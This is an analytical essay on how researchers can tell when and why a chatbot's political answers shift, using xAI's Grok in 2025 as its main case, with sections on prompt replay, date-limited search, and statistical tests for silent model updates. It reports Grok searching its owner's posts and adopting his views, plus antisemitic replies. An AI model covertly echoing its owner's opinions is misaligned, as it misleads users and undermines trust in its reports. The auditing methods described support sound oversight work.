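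An earlier admission by xAI is stronger evidence that the behaviour came from the model's weights. By 13 July, according to The Decoder, the company had added a comment to the prompt conceding that this was not the policy it wanted, and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". xAI had launched its flagship model four days before and had little reason to invent a flaw in it. Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, had reached the same view from outside, telling the Associated Press that the behaviour seemed "baked into the core of Grok".

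The prompt may still have encouraged Grok to look up its owner's opinions. The copy that simonw posted told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and encouraged deep searches of X for details about specific users. Together, these instructions could make a model that has to give an opinion more likely to search for its owner's. A commenter on the page noted that the copy left out the specification of Grok's tools. Running Grok 4 with search on but without the two instructions would have shown how much they contributed.

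### The prompt fix

On 15 July xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt requiring answers to come from its independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". If the model had learned in training to look up Musk's views, this line could suppress the habit but not remove it. Someone running the same model under a different prompt might still have seen it search for Musk's views after the searches had stopped in the public app.

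It is hard to tell when Grok stopped looking up Musk's opinions because xAI edited its prompts several times in the same week. Around the time of xAI's 12 July apology, The Decoder reported that revised prompts warned of bias among X users as well as in the media, and let Grok ignore a user's demand for a particular format on subjective political questions. Either change could have altered the result of Willison's one-word test before xAI added the line about Musk.

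On the same day as the fix, xAI restored an earlier prompt that permitted "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. If Grok's political answers shifted that day, researchers could not tell from the date alone whether they shifted because Grok had stopped following Musk's opinions or because the earlier prompt was back.

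In the line it added because of the surname meme, xAI also told Grok to "trust your own knowledge and values". *Don't Change My View*, a September 2025 study of ideological bias, reprints a Grok 4 prompt with the same wording. The instruction makes Grok depend less on what people post about it and more on its weights. If training had already given the model Musk's views, it could then state them without searching, and his name would no longer appear in the displayed steps.

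### The habit and the lean can start months apart

In the three-step chain from question to answer, the habit belongs to the first step, where the weights and the system prompt shape the search queries. The owner's opinion arrives in the second, among the retrieved documents. Each has its own onset, as a simple formula shows:

average lean = (1 − h) × b + h × m

Here h is the share of runs in which the chatbot adopts its owner's view, b is its average lean in the other runs, and m is the owner's position. All leans range from −1 (against rent caps) to +1 (in favour).

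Suppose a chatbot leans slightly towards rent caps, with b = 0.2. In April the company installs a model that adopts the owner's view in half of all runs whenever it can find one. The owner has never mentioned rent caps, so the search finds nothing and the average stays at 0.2. In June the owner posts that caps are a disaster, which makes m = −1, and the average falls to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4. In September the owner praises caps, which makes m = 1, and the average rises to 0.6.

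Users would see two sharp shifts, in June and September, although the company's only relevant change was the April model. Someone who searched the June release notes for a cause would find none and might conclude that the company had played no part.

Answers on other subjects would have shifted on other dates. If the owner had been posting about immigration for years, answers on immigration would have shifted in April, as soon as the new model arrived. Answers would not have shifted on subjects where the owner's view matched the chatbot's existing lean. Looking up the owner's opinions therefore produces a recognisable pattern in which answers on some subjects shift together when the new model arrives, and answers on others shift one subject at a time, after the owner first posts about each.

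As with the model that always looks up "rent control failures", a test with search turned off would show that the June shift came from retrieval, but not that the chatbot habitually looks up its owner's opinions. The search queries would show that habit, if the operator displays them and someone has saved them.

Real cases do not always fit the formula. When AFP asked about the New York election, Grok replied that Musk's latest posts did not mention it, but that the Democrat Zohran Mamdani's proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, "could conflict with Elon's vision". It had evidently inferred Musk's likely position from other material, perhaps from its training. Answers on rent caps might therefore have shifted a little in April, before the owner had said anything about them.

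### The biggest threat to Western civilisation

An answer from the same week shows how hard it is to separate these causes. On 10 July a user on X asked Grok what the biggest current threat to Western civilisation was and how Grok would mitigate it. Grok named "societal polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation", citing the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report, the political analyst Ian Bremmer's list of top risks and government assessments. Musk replied, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning" (Latin Times, 2025).

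By the next morning Grok was giving low fertility rates as the greatest risk, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) notes that the new answer matched Musk's own position. xAI could have edited the prompt or installed a new model overnight. Or an unchanged Grok could have retrieved Musk's complaint and the replies to it. Each explanation predicts different results from tests on both days:

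| Explanation | With search off | Sources of the new answer | Related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | Changes if the edit concerns opinions; may not if it concerns which sources to trust | Fewer of any type that the edit discredits | Many shift after a general edit; only close variants after a narrow one |
| New model | Probably changes | No clear prediction | Many shift, including some with no political content |
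| Retrieval of Musk's post and the replies | Stays the same | The post, the replies or articles about them | Only those whose searches lead to the same posts |

A new model is the least likely of the three explanations. The Daily Beast's *Musk Is Already Raging at His ‘Idiotic’ New-and-Improved AI Chatbot* (2025) attributes the first answer to Grok 4, so the launch on 9 July cannot explain why the second one differed. xAI would have had to retrain, check and release another version overnight. This explanation would be more plausible only if the bot on X was still running Grok 3 when it gave the first answer.

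Retrieval could have led Grok to change its answer to low fertility, but Musk's reply alone was not enough, because it called the first answer idiotic without saying what the right one was. The Daily Beast could not tell which answer he wanted either, since he had previously named declining birthrates, Democratic state judges and empathy as the biggest threats. Grok would have had to find low fertility in an older post or another user's reply. Musk's older remarks were already public on 10 July, but they had not determined the first answer.

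His complaint might have changed that. Before it, there was no particular reason for a search of X for "biggest threat to Western civilisation" to lead to Musk. Afterwards, the search could return a heavily discussed thread in which he appeared, and a model that tended to look up his opinions might then have searched for his views on the subject.

The surviving evidence favours an edited prompt as the explanation. The Decoder reports that Grok received new instructions on 11 July, including one to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Grok's first answer had relied on institutional reports and expert lists, which it might well have treated as secondary sources under that instruction. The update also coincided with a rightward shift on more than half of the questions in a New York Times survey, which one thread about civilisation is unlikely to have caused.

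The reported instruction doesn't mention fertility, so something else must have supplied the new answer. It could have been another line in the prompt, an association in the model's weights or Musk's posts. The prompt edit and retrieval may also have worked together, with Grok relying more on the posts it found on X once it discounted the World Economic Forum. A saved list of the second answer's sources would help decide between these possibilities.

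The difference could also be due to chance, because two single answers to an open-ended question can easily differ. But the second answer appears in a Times investigation that examined thousands of responses and found that Grok's answers followed Musk's interventions, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be if two screenshots were the only evidence.

### When the owner promises a fix

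Musk's reply of 10 July suggested that an edit was coming. It was also new text that Grok could retrieve, so it could have caused a change even if nobody at xAI acted on it.

An example with invented probabilities shows how this weakens the clue. Suppose that on an ordinary night, the probability that the company changes a given answer by editing its prompt is 0.10, and the probability that new posts change the answer is 0.02. After the owner complains publicly, these rise to 0.60 and 0.30. An edit is now six times as likely as before, but retrieval is fifteen times as likely, so an edit has gone from being five times as likely as retrieval to only twice as likely.

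A tester could separate the two roles using the filters in xAI's developer interface. With web search off, the tester could limit Grok's search of X to posts from before 10 July. If Grok still named low fertility, it did not need the complaint to do so. The tester could then also exclude Musk's account to see whether his older posts mattered. This test works only while xAI offers the same model, and it can miss the effect of a prompt that exists only in the public app.

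The time at which an answer changed can help distinguish retrieval from a staff edit, if someone recorded it precisely enough. A model can retrieve a post within minutes, but somebody has to write and release an edit. A change ten minutes after the complaint would suggest retrieval, while a change at 9 AM the next day, when the thread was already fading, would suggest a staff edit. A report that the answer changed "by the next morning" is too vague to support either explanation.

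A promise to change a chatbot also doesn't reliably show when the change was made. CNBC reported that in June Musk agreed with a user who said "leftist indoctrination" had manipulated Grok, and said he was working on it. Staff could have made the resulting change that night or several weeks later.

### Did Musk's company intend it?

Willison thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended". Grok's prompt called for sources from all sides, Grok looked up Musk's views for only some questions, and anyone who opened its reasoning could see his name. Someone secretly planting an owner's opinions would probably have chosen a less conspicuous method. xAI disowned the behaviour within days.

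Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) was harsher. It called Willison's discovery "the real smoking gun" and considered it more revealing than the antisemitic posts of the week before. On this reading, it matters little how Grok got Musk's views, because people who asked about Israel or immigration still received them from a product that his company trained, sold and advertised as "maximally truth-seeking".

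There is a strong case that the searches were an accident, in the sense that nobody ordered them. That does less to clear xAI of responsibility, because the company chose the training, gave the model a tool that could search a single person's posts, and released it without the usual technical report on how it works. Musk had also repeatedly complained in public about answers he disliked and promised to change them. If the model had learned about those complaints, it could reasonably have inferred that its makers wanted it to agree with him, and his conduct would have helped create the behavior even if he never asked for it.

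xAI also bore more responsibility for the searches once it knew about them. It may not have noticed them before 10 July. After Howard and Willison published their results, leaving the behavior in place would have been a decision, and every opinion Musk posted would have worked much like an instruction to Grok. xAI changed the prompt five days later. A better test of its intentions is whether it also made the promised fix to the model, which an outsider could check by giving later versions the same questions without the protective lines in the prompt.

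### Later versions and other companies

Grok still criticises its owner at times. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Grok criticised Musk for associating with a Nazi on X. That is some evidence against blanket loyalty, but it is of little use in judging Grok's July 2025 habit of looking up Musk's opinions. Grok 3 had also named Musk as a spreader of misinformation, and a chatbot can criticise its owner's conduct in one answer and adopt his opinion on immigration in the next.

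The question also applies to other companies. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) examines whether AI systems play down controversies about their creators. A chatbot could do that from its weights alone, leaving no trace in its search queries. Looking up an owner's politics is easier to detect, but Grok may be an unusually clear case because its owner posts constantly about politics on the network it searches. If ChatGPT searched for the opinions of OpenAI's leaders on rent caps, it might find nothing and answer as it would have without the search.

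Researchers could test whether a model looks up its owner's opinions by changing who the owner appears to be. They could tell the model in its system prompt that it was built by a different company, one whose head holds well-known opinions, and then ask for its view on rent caps with search on. If the model began to include that person's name in its search queries, it would have the habit, whether or not its real owner had posted anything.

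## Can an earlier version be rebuilt to date a shift?

People usually notice a shift only after the company has replaced the earlier version of its chatbot. If nobody saved that version's answers, a researcher can try to rebuild the version from what survives. Grok's system prompt is the easiest part to recover, because xAI shared its July 2025 changes to the prompt on the code-hosting site GitHub, as Willison noted at the time. Prompt replay means running a model with an old published prompt to approximate the chatbot as it was when that prompt was in use.

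### The New York Times replay

In September 2025 *The New York Times* published an analysis of Grok based on prompt replay. Using the developer interface, its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago, under a series of dated prompts. The Decoder gives the fullest summary of the method.

By the prompt of 11 July, answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. On about a third, most of them about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, they had moved to the left, according to a passage from the article quoted by the data-visualisation blog FlowingData. *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, from the German technology site heise, reports that xAI's first update after the antisemitic replies moved the answers significantly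 to the left, and that this shift reversed within days.

One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". Under the prompt in place by 6 July, which told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, it replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

The main advantage of this method is that the news can be the same for every version. If the company in the rent-cap example had published both Monday's and Tuesday's prompts, a researcher could run them on the same model on the same afternoon. Any consistent difference would come from the prompts' wording, because the newspaper story would be equally available to both.

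The published counts are not decisive. More than half of the 41 answers (at least 21) moved right, and a third (about 14) moved left. If those 35 answers had each moved left or right at random, 21 or more would have gone right about 16 percent of the time. The split by subject is better evidence, because answers to economic and social questions would be unlikely to move in opposite directions by chance. The counts also don't distinguish a slight change of tone from a complete reversal.

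### Model version, runs and search

To interpret the replay, a reader needs to know which model the reporters used, how often they asked each question and whether search was on. The summaries in The Decoder, heise and FlowingData contain only clues to these details, as does the radio station WBUR's (2025) introduction to an interview with one of the reporters.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, so the prompts come from both before and after a change of model. If the reporters used one model throughout, some prompts may have run on a model they never accompanied in public. If they switched models along with the prompts, the results combine the effects of both.

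heise reports that the *Times* asked its questions repeatedly, and WBUR mentions "thousands of answers". The summaries describe at least six set-ups: the prompts of 16 May, 6 July, 11 July and 15 July, the one that followed the antisemitic replies, and one with none of these prompts. If 2,000 answers were spread evenly, there would be about eight per question in each set-up, though "thousands" may mean many more.

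Eight runs are too few to detect a small shift on a single question. If a chatbot is equally likely to answer yes or no, two sets of eight answers will typically differ by about 25 percentage points by chance. Averaged over 41 questions, that difference shrinks to about four points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single question.

The refusal for lack of neutral statistics weakly suggests that search was off, since a model with search could have looked some up. If it was off, the replay may have understated the effect of some edits. For example, an instruction not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media can have more effect when the model is reading newspaper articles. If search was on, every version could read whatever was online when the reporters ran the test, including later stories about Grok's bias.

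### What a replay isolates

Using the terms of the earlier chain from question to answer, the two shifts are:

replayed shift = answer(same weights, new prompt, same web) − answer(same weights, old prompt, same web)

observed shift = answer(new weights, new prompt, new web) − answer(old weights, old prompt, old web)

A replay's answers are sure to match the original ones only if changes to the model's weights and the web made no difference and the published prompts were complete. None of this can be assumed for July 2025. A replay of the prompt published on the evening of 7 July would lack the three lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies, unless the researcher added them from xAI's later statement.

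A replay estimates how far a given prompt wording moves the answers, but it doesn't measure when a shift began. The researcher takes that date from the publication record, which can lag behind the prompt in use, and would need answers saved at the time to confirm it.

The Decoder reports that a version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to ChatGPT's or Gemini's. It concludes that deliberate editorial choices caused the public Grok's slant. The comparison is good evidence that the prompts produced much of the slant on these questions. It is weaker evidence of intent, since xAI presumably did not set out to move a third of the answers to the left. The business version may also have had its own instructions, like the unseen text that Convovo later found in its requests to Grok.

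Real edits often change several lines at once, so replaying the whole prompt cannot show which line caused a shift. Researchers have more control when they write the edit themselves. *Don't Change My View* took the published Grok 4 prompt and rewrote a copy to favour a conservative Christian worldview, while keeping its structure and tone. The paper's method for detecting ideological bias appeared to work on this long prompt as well as on short artificial ones. A researcher could apply the same control to xAI's edits by adding the changed lines one at a time.

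### When the old model is gone

Nobody can now repeat the *Times* replay on the original models through xAI's developer interface. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, the company retired Grok 3 and the July 2025 version of Grok 4 at noon Pacific time that day and redirected requests for either to Grok 4.3. Oracle, which also offered Grok 4 on its cloud service, set 15 August as the end of access there (Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*).

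Running an old prompt on a newer model can give very different answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. Scripted users revealed their views on abortion over several turns, asked whether it should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. A language model scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

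When Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3's averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on the turn. The 9.2 comes from only a few dozen answers, because Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user pressed a second time, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. Both versions gave conservative users conservative answers.

The average showed almost none of this. With refusals counted as a neutral 5, the mean for all users fell only from 5.10 to 4.72. Timoneda could make the comparison only because he had saved the February conversations. He notes that they show that Grok changed, but not why.

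A newer model's training data may also cover later events. Grok 4.3's could include reports about "MechaHitler", and using a prompt from July 2025 would not remove that knowledge. Giving the model an old date does not reliably solve this problem. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and its answer showed no knowledge of a meeting. When they added that its knowledge ended in November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since the press had discussed the visit in October, but the added line still changed the answer. Anyone replaying an old prompt should therefore keep the date line the same across versions, or test its effect separately.

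Models with published weights can still be run after their developers retire them. Timoneda ran Mistral, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma models on local machines, and anyone who keeps the weights can question the same models years from now.

### Searching as if it were last July

A full rebuild also needs the pages and posts that the chatbot found at the time. The nearest substitute is to restrict today's search. The table shows the limits that programmers can set. It draws on xAI's guides to searching X and the web, OpenAI's guide to web search, Anthropic's *Web search tool* and TanStack's *Perplexity Search*, which explains how to connect Perplexity's search service to other companies' models.

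| Search tool | Date limits | Account or site limits |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, posts on X | Start and end dates | Up to 20 accounts allowed, or up to 20 excluded |
| xAI, web | None listed | Up to 5 sites allowed, or up to 5 excluded |
| OpenAI | None listed | Up to 100 sites allowed, or up to 100 blocked |
| Anthropic | None listed | A list of allowed or blocked sites |
| Perplexity's search service | Earliest and latest dates | Up to 20 sites allowed, or up to 20 excluded |

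OpenAI also has a mode that uses only stored pages, but its guide lists no way to choose the date of the copies. Perplexity's service can limit results by date, but a researcher who connects it to another company's model is no longer testing the Perplexity chatbot.

xAI's date limits work in whole days, which begin at midnight Coordinated Universal Time. A search that ends on 8 July 2025 therefore stops at 5 PM Pacific time on 7 July, six hours before the code change that preceded the antisemitic replies. Moving the limit to 9 July extends the search to 5 PM on 8 July, after xAI had disabled the bot. No setting stops in between, when the trouble was developing. The tool also ignores dates in the wrong format, so a typing error could remove the limit without the researcher noticing.

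A larger gap is that xAI's limits apply when Grok searches for posts, but not when it fetches a post with its replies. Grok could find a post from 9 July, open the thread and read a reply that Musk wrote a day later, even if the researcher had excluded the later date and Musk's account. The response lists each tool Grok used, so the researcher can identify and discard runs in which it opened a thread. Discarding them makes the test better controlled but less realistic, because the public Grok may have been reading threads too.

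Excluding Musk's account removes only his own posts. Posts that quote him remain, as do articles about his views if web search is on. The search may also replace his posts with the next ones in the ranking. If so, the comparison measures the effect of that replacement, not the effect of removing his opinions from the web.

### Why a date limit does not restore the old results

Many pages change after publication, and search engines often fail to detect the changes. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date limits of Google and DuckDuckGo with about 390 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. They searched each engine for pages from before the day the question opened, and fetched about 100 pages per question. They then used a language model to check the pages for information from after that cutoff.

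About a third of the pages contained some evidence about the outcome. At least one page contained major evidence for 71 percent of the questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the outcome outright for 41 percent of the questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo.

The later information got in by several routes. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. The "related articles" section of a 2016 article mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Similarly, a June article about rent caps could now carry a July headline about the city that scrapped its cap.

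Pages were less likely to contain information from after the date limit when the limit was more recent, presumably because they had had less time to change. On Google, 46 percent of pages contained later information for limits set in 2021, compared with 27 percent for limits set in 2025. These rates are for ordinary search engines, so those for chatbots' search tools could be higher or lower.

The leaked pages also changed a model's answers. El Lahib and colleagues had a model forecast 93 of the questions and measured its error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. With pages free of later information, the score was 0.24, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50 percent every time. With the pages that leaked most, it fell to 0.11.

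Even if every page were intact, today's ranking would still reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues describe a search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, that returned results about American politics near the top. The date became associated with American politics only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known during the pandemic. The researchers regard such cases as strong hints, not proof, because they cannot see how the ranking works.

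They suggest using simple keyword matching or an older ranking model instead. That suits forecasting tests, which only need to keep later knowledge out. But dating a slant requires the results the chatbot actually received, and a different ranking would not supply them, even if it used no later knowledge.

On X, like and repost counts cause a similar problem. Suppose that on 8 July one post had 40 likes and another had 900, and that a news report later brought the first post to 60,000. If Grok searched that day's posts now, sorted by "Top", that post would probably rank first, although Grok would probably have missed it at the time. Deleted posts would not appear.

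### Archives of pages and posts

X sells search access to its full archive, which goes back to 2006. A researcher could count the surviving posts about white South Africans on each day of May 2025 to estimate how much material was available to Grok. The archive does not record which posts Grok's search returned.

Web archives can show what a page contained on the day it was captured. But the researcher first has to know which pages the chatbot read, and running the search again will not reliably reveal that. The most promising approach is to combine a list of sources saved when the chatbot answered with archived copies of those pages. Even then, some copies may date from the wrong day, and some pages may have no copy.

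El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen collections of dated pages and describe one by the company FutureSearch, which stored pages before the outcomes of its forecasting questions became known. When a model searches, the system asks Google for results and returns only those in the collection. The contents are therefore old, but Google's current ranking still determines their order, a bias FutureSearch acknowledges.

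How much an outsider can save also depends on the company. OpenAI lists the addresses the model consulted. Anthropic provides each page's address, title and date of last update, but encrypts the text Claude read, apart from up to 150 characters of each cited passage. A researcher who wants the full text has to download the page separately, and may get a different version. Perplexity's search service returns readable excerpts, which are easier to keep.

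### Does the rebuilt version match what users saw?

The question about political violence is a reason to be cautious about replays. Grok declined to answer it when the *Times* replayed the prompt of 16 May. In June, however, the public Grok told a user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", and Musk promised to fix it. If the May prompt was still in use, the replay failed to reproduce the kind of answer that had started the dispute. The user's wording, the surrounding thread, a live search or an intervening edit could each explain the difference.

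Researchers can check a replay against saved conversations. The collection by Migliarini and colleagues contains public exchanges with Grok from March to October 2025. Before xAI retired the models, a researcher could have asked the replayed versions the questions users posted in May and July, then compared the difference between their answers with the difference between Grok's real replies in those months. A close match would have made the replay much more convincing, though the deleted replies would have left gaps.

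Answers in the public apps also depend on who is asking. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory gives a rough measure of how much. The Algorithms+Elections Project ran it from 31 October to 3 November 2026, with 160 users in five states that had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions about the candidates, the Trump administration and local election news. Two language models from different companies rated the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans), with no indication of which ones had used memory.

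The researchers asked twice with memory on and twice with it off, which let them subtract ordinary variation. The gap between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two answers without it, or about 0.1 points on the scale. The average move toward the participant's own party was 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points by the same conversion. These results are preliminary and may understate personalisation as a whole, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

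Individual answers moved much further. In one example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, and the difference between the two answers reflects ordinary variation as well as the effect of memory.

To compare these effects with the shifts that observers try to date, we can express each as a share of its scale. The scales, questions and judges differ, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

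| Difference | Size | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with memory on, toward the user's party | 0.08 of 6 points | 1% |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4.3 on abortion, all users, refusals counted as neutral | 0.38 of 10 points | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 on abortion, strongly liberal and strongly conservative users | 3.6 of 10 points | 36% |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4.3 on abortion, strongly liberal users who got a position | 4.5 to 5.3 of 10 points | 45–53% |

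The summaries of the *Times* replay give the number of answers that moved but not how far they moved, so the replay cannot be added to the table.

Memory is far too weak to explain a change like the one Timoneda found among strongly liberal users. It could matter more for small shifts in an average, but there the effects on Democrats and Republicans partly cancel. If the Princeton average applies equally to both parties, the combined effect is:

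average shift toward Republicans = 0.10 × (share of Republicans − share of Democrats)

Suppose 70 percent of the people posting ChatGPT's answers in June are Democrats and 30 percent are Republicans, and the proportions reverse in July. The average posted answer then moves 0.08 standard deviations to the right, even though ChatGPT treats each person the same as before. A careful study might detect this shift, but few users would notice it.

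The GPT-5.5 row suggests that what a user writes in a conversation with a chatbot can affect its answers much more than memory of earlier conversations. Timoneda's scripted users had discussed abortion at length before asking about it, and pressed for a direct answer, so ordinary conversations probably have a smaller effect. But the *Times* used standard survey questions, while most people who call on Grok on X do so in the middle of a thread. If xAI's edits changed how strongly Grok adopted the tone or opinions of that thread, a replay without the thread would miss much of the shift that users saw.

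## How can an outsider tell that the model or its instructions changed?

A replay starts after the old version has gone. A simpler method is to start earlier, asking the chatbot the same questions every week with search off and checking whether the answers still follow the same pattern. The questions should have nothing to do with politics or the news, so that news coverage can't explain a sudden change in the answers. For example, a newspaper story about rent caps would not change how a chatbot describes a bank's history.

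### Version names and release notes

The easiest evidence to get is what the company announces. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine developers on how well they document changes to models already in use. All nine give their models dated or numbered names in the developer interface, and eight publish release notes. The notes cover launches and prices much better than changes in how an existing model behaves. xAI scored 15 out of 37, a little below the average of 16.4.

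A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. Some names are aliases that point to the version the company currently recommends. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine developers publish which dated version each alias stands for. More specific names are safer, but companies redirect those too. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

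A model may change its answers even if its name includes a version date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked the GPT-4.1 version dated 14 April 2025 how much to invest in a fictional start-up, varying only the founder's name, gender and university. The model gave 5,400 answers in September 2025 and another 5,400 a year later. In 2025 it gave founders with French names 0.3 standard deviations more than founders with white American names. In 2026 the gap had disappeared, and a rerun five weeks later gave similar results.

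The evidence for a change is moderate. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini tracked differed between the two years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test. The 2025 program did not save the model name that OpenAI returned with each answer.

Developers disclose even less about their public apps. None of the seven developers that run both a chatbot and a developer interface discloses which dated version the chatbot is using. Abraham and Bucknall also found no developer that lets outsiders verify the version it reports.

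### The 2023 study of ChatGPT's drift

People have complained about undocumented changes almost since ChatGPT was released. In July 2023 Willison called the lack of release notes possibly the biggest story in a dispute over whether GPT-4 was getting worse. The dispute was about *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

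Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent. The share of 1,506 opinion survey questions it answered fell from 97.6 to 22.1 percent, and in June it often replied that an AI has no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of the questions, but 27 percent of its answers had changed. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, only 2.8 percent of the answers differed for the March version and 7 percent for the June version, so chance explains little of the change.

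Critics objected that a model's behaviour can change without its capability changing. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When the critics added composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. The revised study used equal numbers of primes and composites, and the March version of GPT-4 still scored 84 percent. But many of the study's composites were easy, such as even numbers, while the critics had removed any number with a factor below 30.

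The code-writing test supports the critics more clearly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52 to 10 percent because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the marks removed, the share rose from 52 to 70 percent. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou himself saying it is very difficult to call either model better or worse in general.

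The objection matters less for political slant, because slant is behaviour. A chatbot that could still argue for rent caps but no longer does has changed in the way users care about. The study is also a poor guide to silent changes, since OpenAI offered the two versions under different names and the researchers knew which was which.

### Comparing answers from two dates

To detect a change that nobody has announced, a tester has to work from the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem: do two samples of text come from the same distribution? Applied to two dates, their method works like this:

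1. Choose about 25 neutral prompts, such as unfinished passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue.
2. With search off, collect about ten answers to each and save the settings.
3. Repeat this on the second date with the same prompts and settings.
4. Measure how far apart the two samples are.
5. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new groups and measure again. Do this about a thousand times.

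If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits produce a gap as large as the real one, the tester concludes that something changed.

The measure in step 4 is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It asks whether answers from the same date resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other date. In symbols:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 × E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two answers to the same prompt from the first date, b and b′ are two from the second, E is the average over all such pairs, and k scores how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues get the best results with a k that counts the positions at which both texts have the same token (a word or piece of a word).

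Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour" and k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. In March the model's answer is "red" 80 percent of the time and "blue" 20 percent. In April it is each half the time. Two March answers match with probability 0.68, two April answers with probability 0.5, and a March answer and an April answer with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would have been zero if the April percentages had been the same as March's.

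In simulations with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test typically caught 77 percent of moderate changes, such as compressing the weights to save money. It detected nearly all switches to a different model, though it missed about a quarter of those between closely related models. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per check. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, including every one that Perplexity offered.

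*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test usually caught less than 20 percent of compressed versions of smaller models. It also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, which would produce false alarms. A tester can guard against false alarms by collecting the first sample on several days, so that it includes the ordinary variation between the company's machines.

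### Tracking the model's word probabilities

A model computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Some developer interfaces report the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, which carry much more information than the chosen word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record its probabilities. After several repeats, they compare the averages from two periods:

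S = average over tokens of | mean log probability before − mean log probability after |

The same shuffling as before shows whether S is larger than chance would produce.

When a company does not report probabilities, a tester can look for prompts that make the model almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. At the lowest temperature setting, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the words disappears from the answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found such prompts for about three-quarters of the 131 services they searched.

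The table compares the three methods on small, deliberate changes to open models. The score is the probability that a test ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The third row comes from a larger set of models and changes than the first two rows do.

| Method | What the tester must see | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
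| MMD on longer answers | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | Probabilities of the first token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts | First word | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Both newer methods have found changes in commercial services. The log-probability team monitored 189 services for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, including one in Grok 4 between July and October 2025. The Grok 4 change might have been the model fix that xAI had promised in July, or just new hardware. The near-tie method flagged 8 of 53 services in 23 days. For one of the eight, the provider confirmed in its public log that it had redirected the name to a different model.

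Frequent testing needs a stricter threshold. A daily test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. The log-probability team therefore counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations, and the near-tie team counted only shifts that lasted four days or more.

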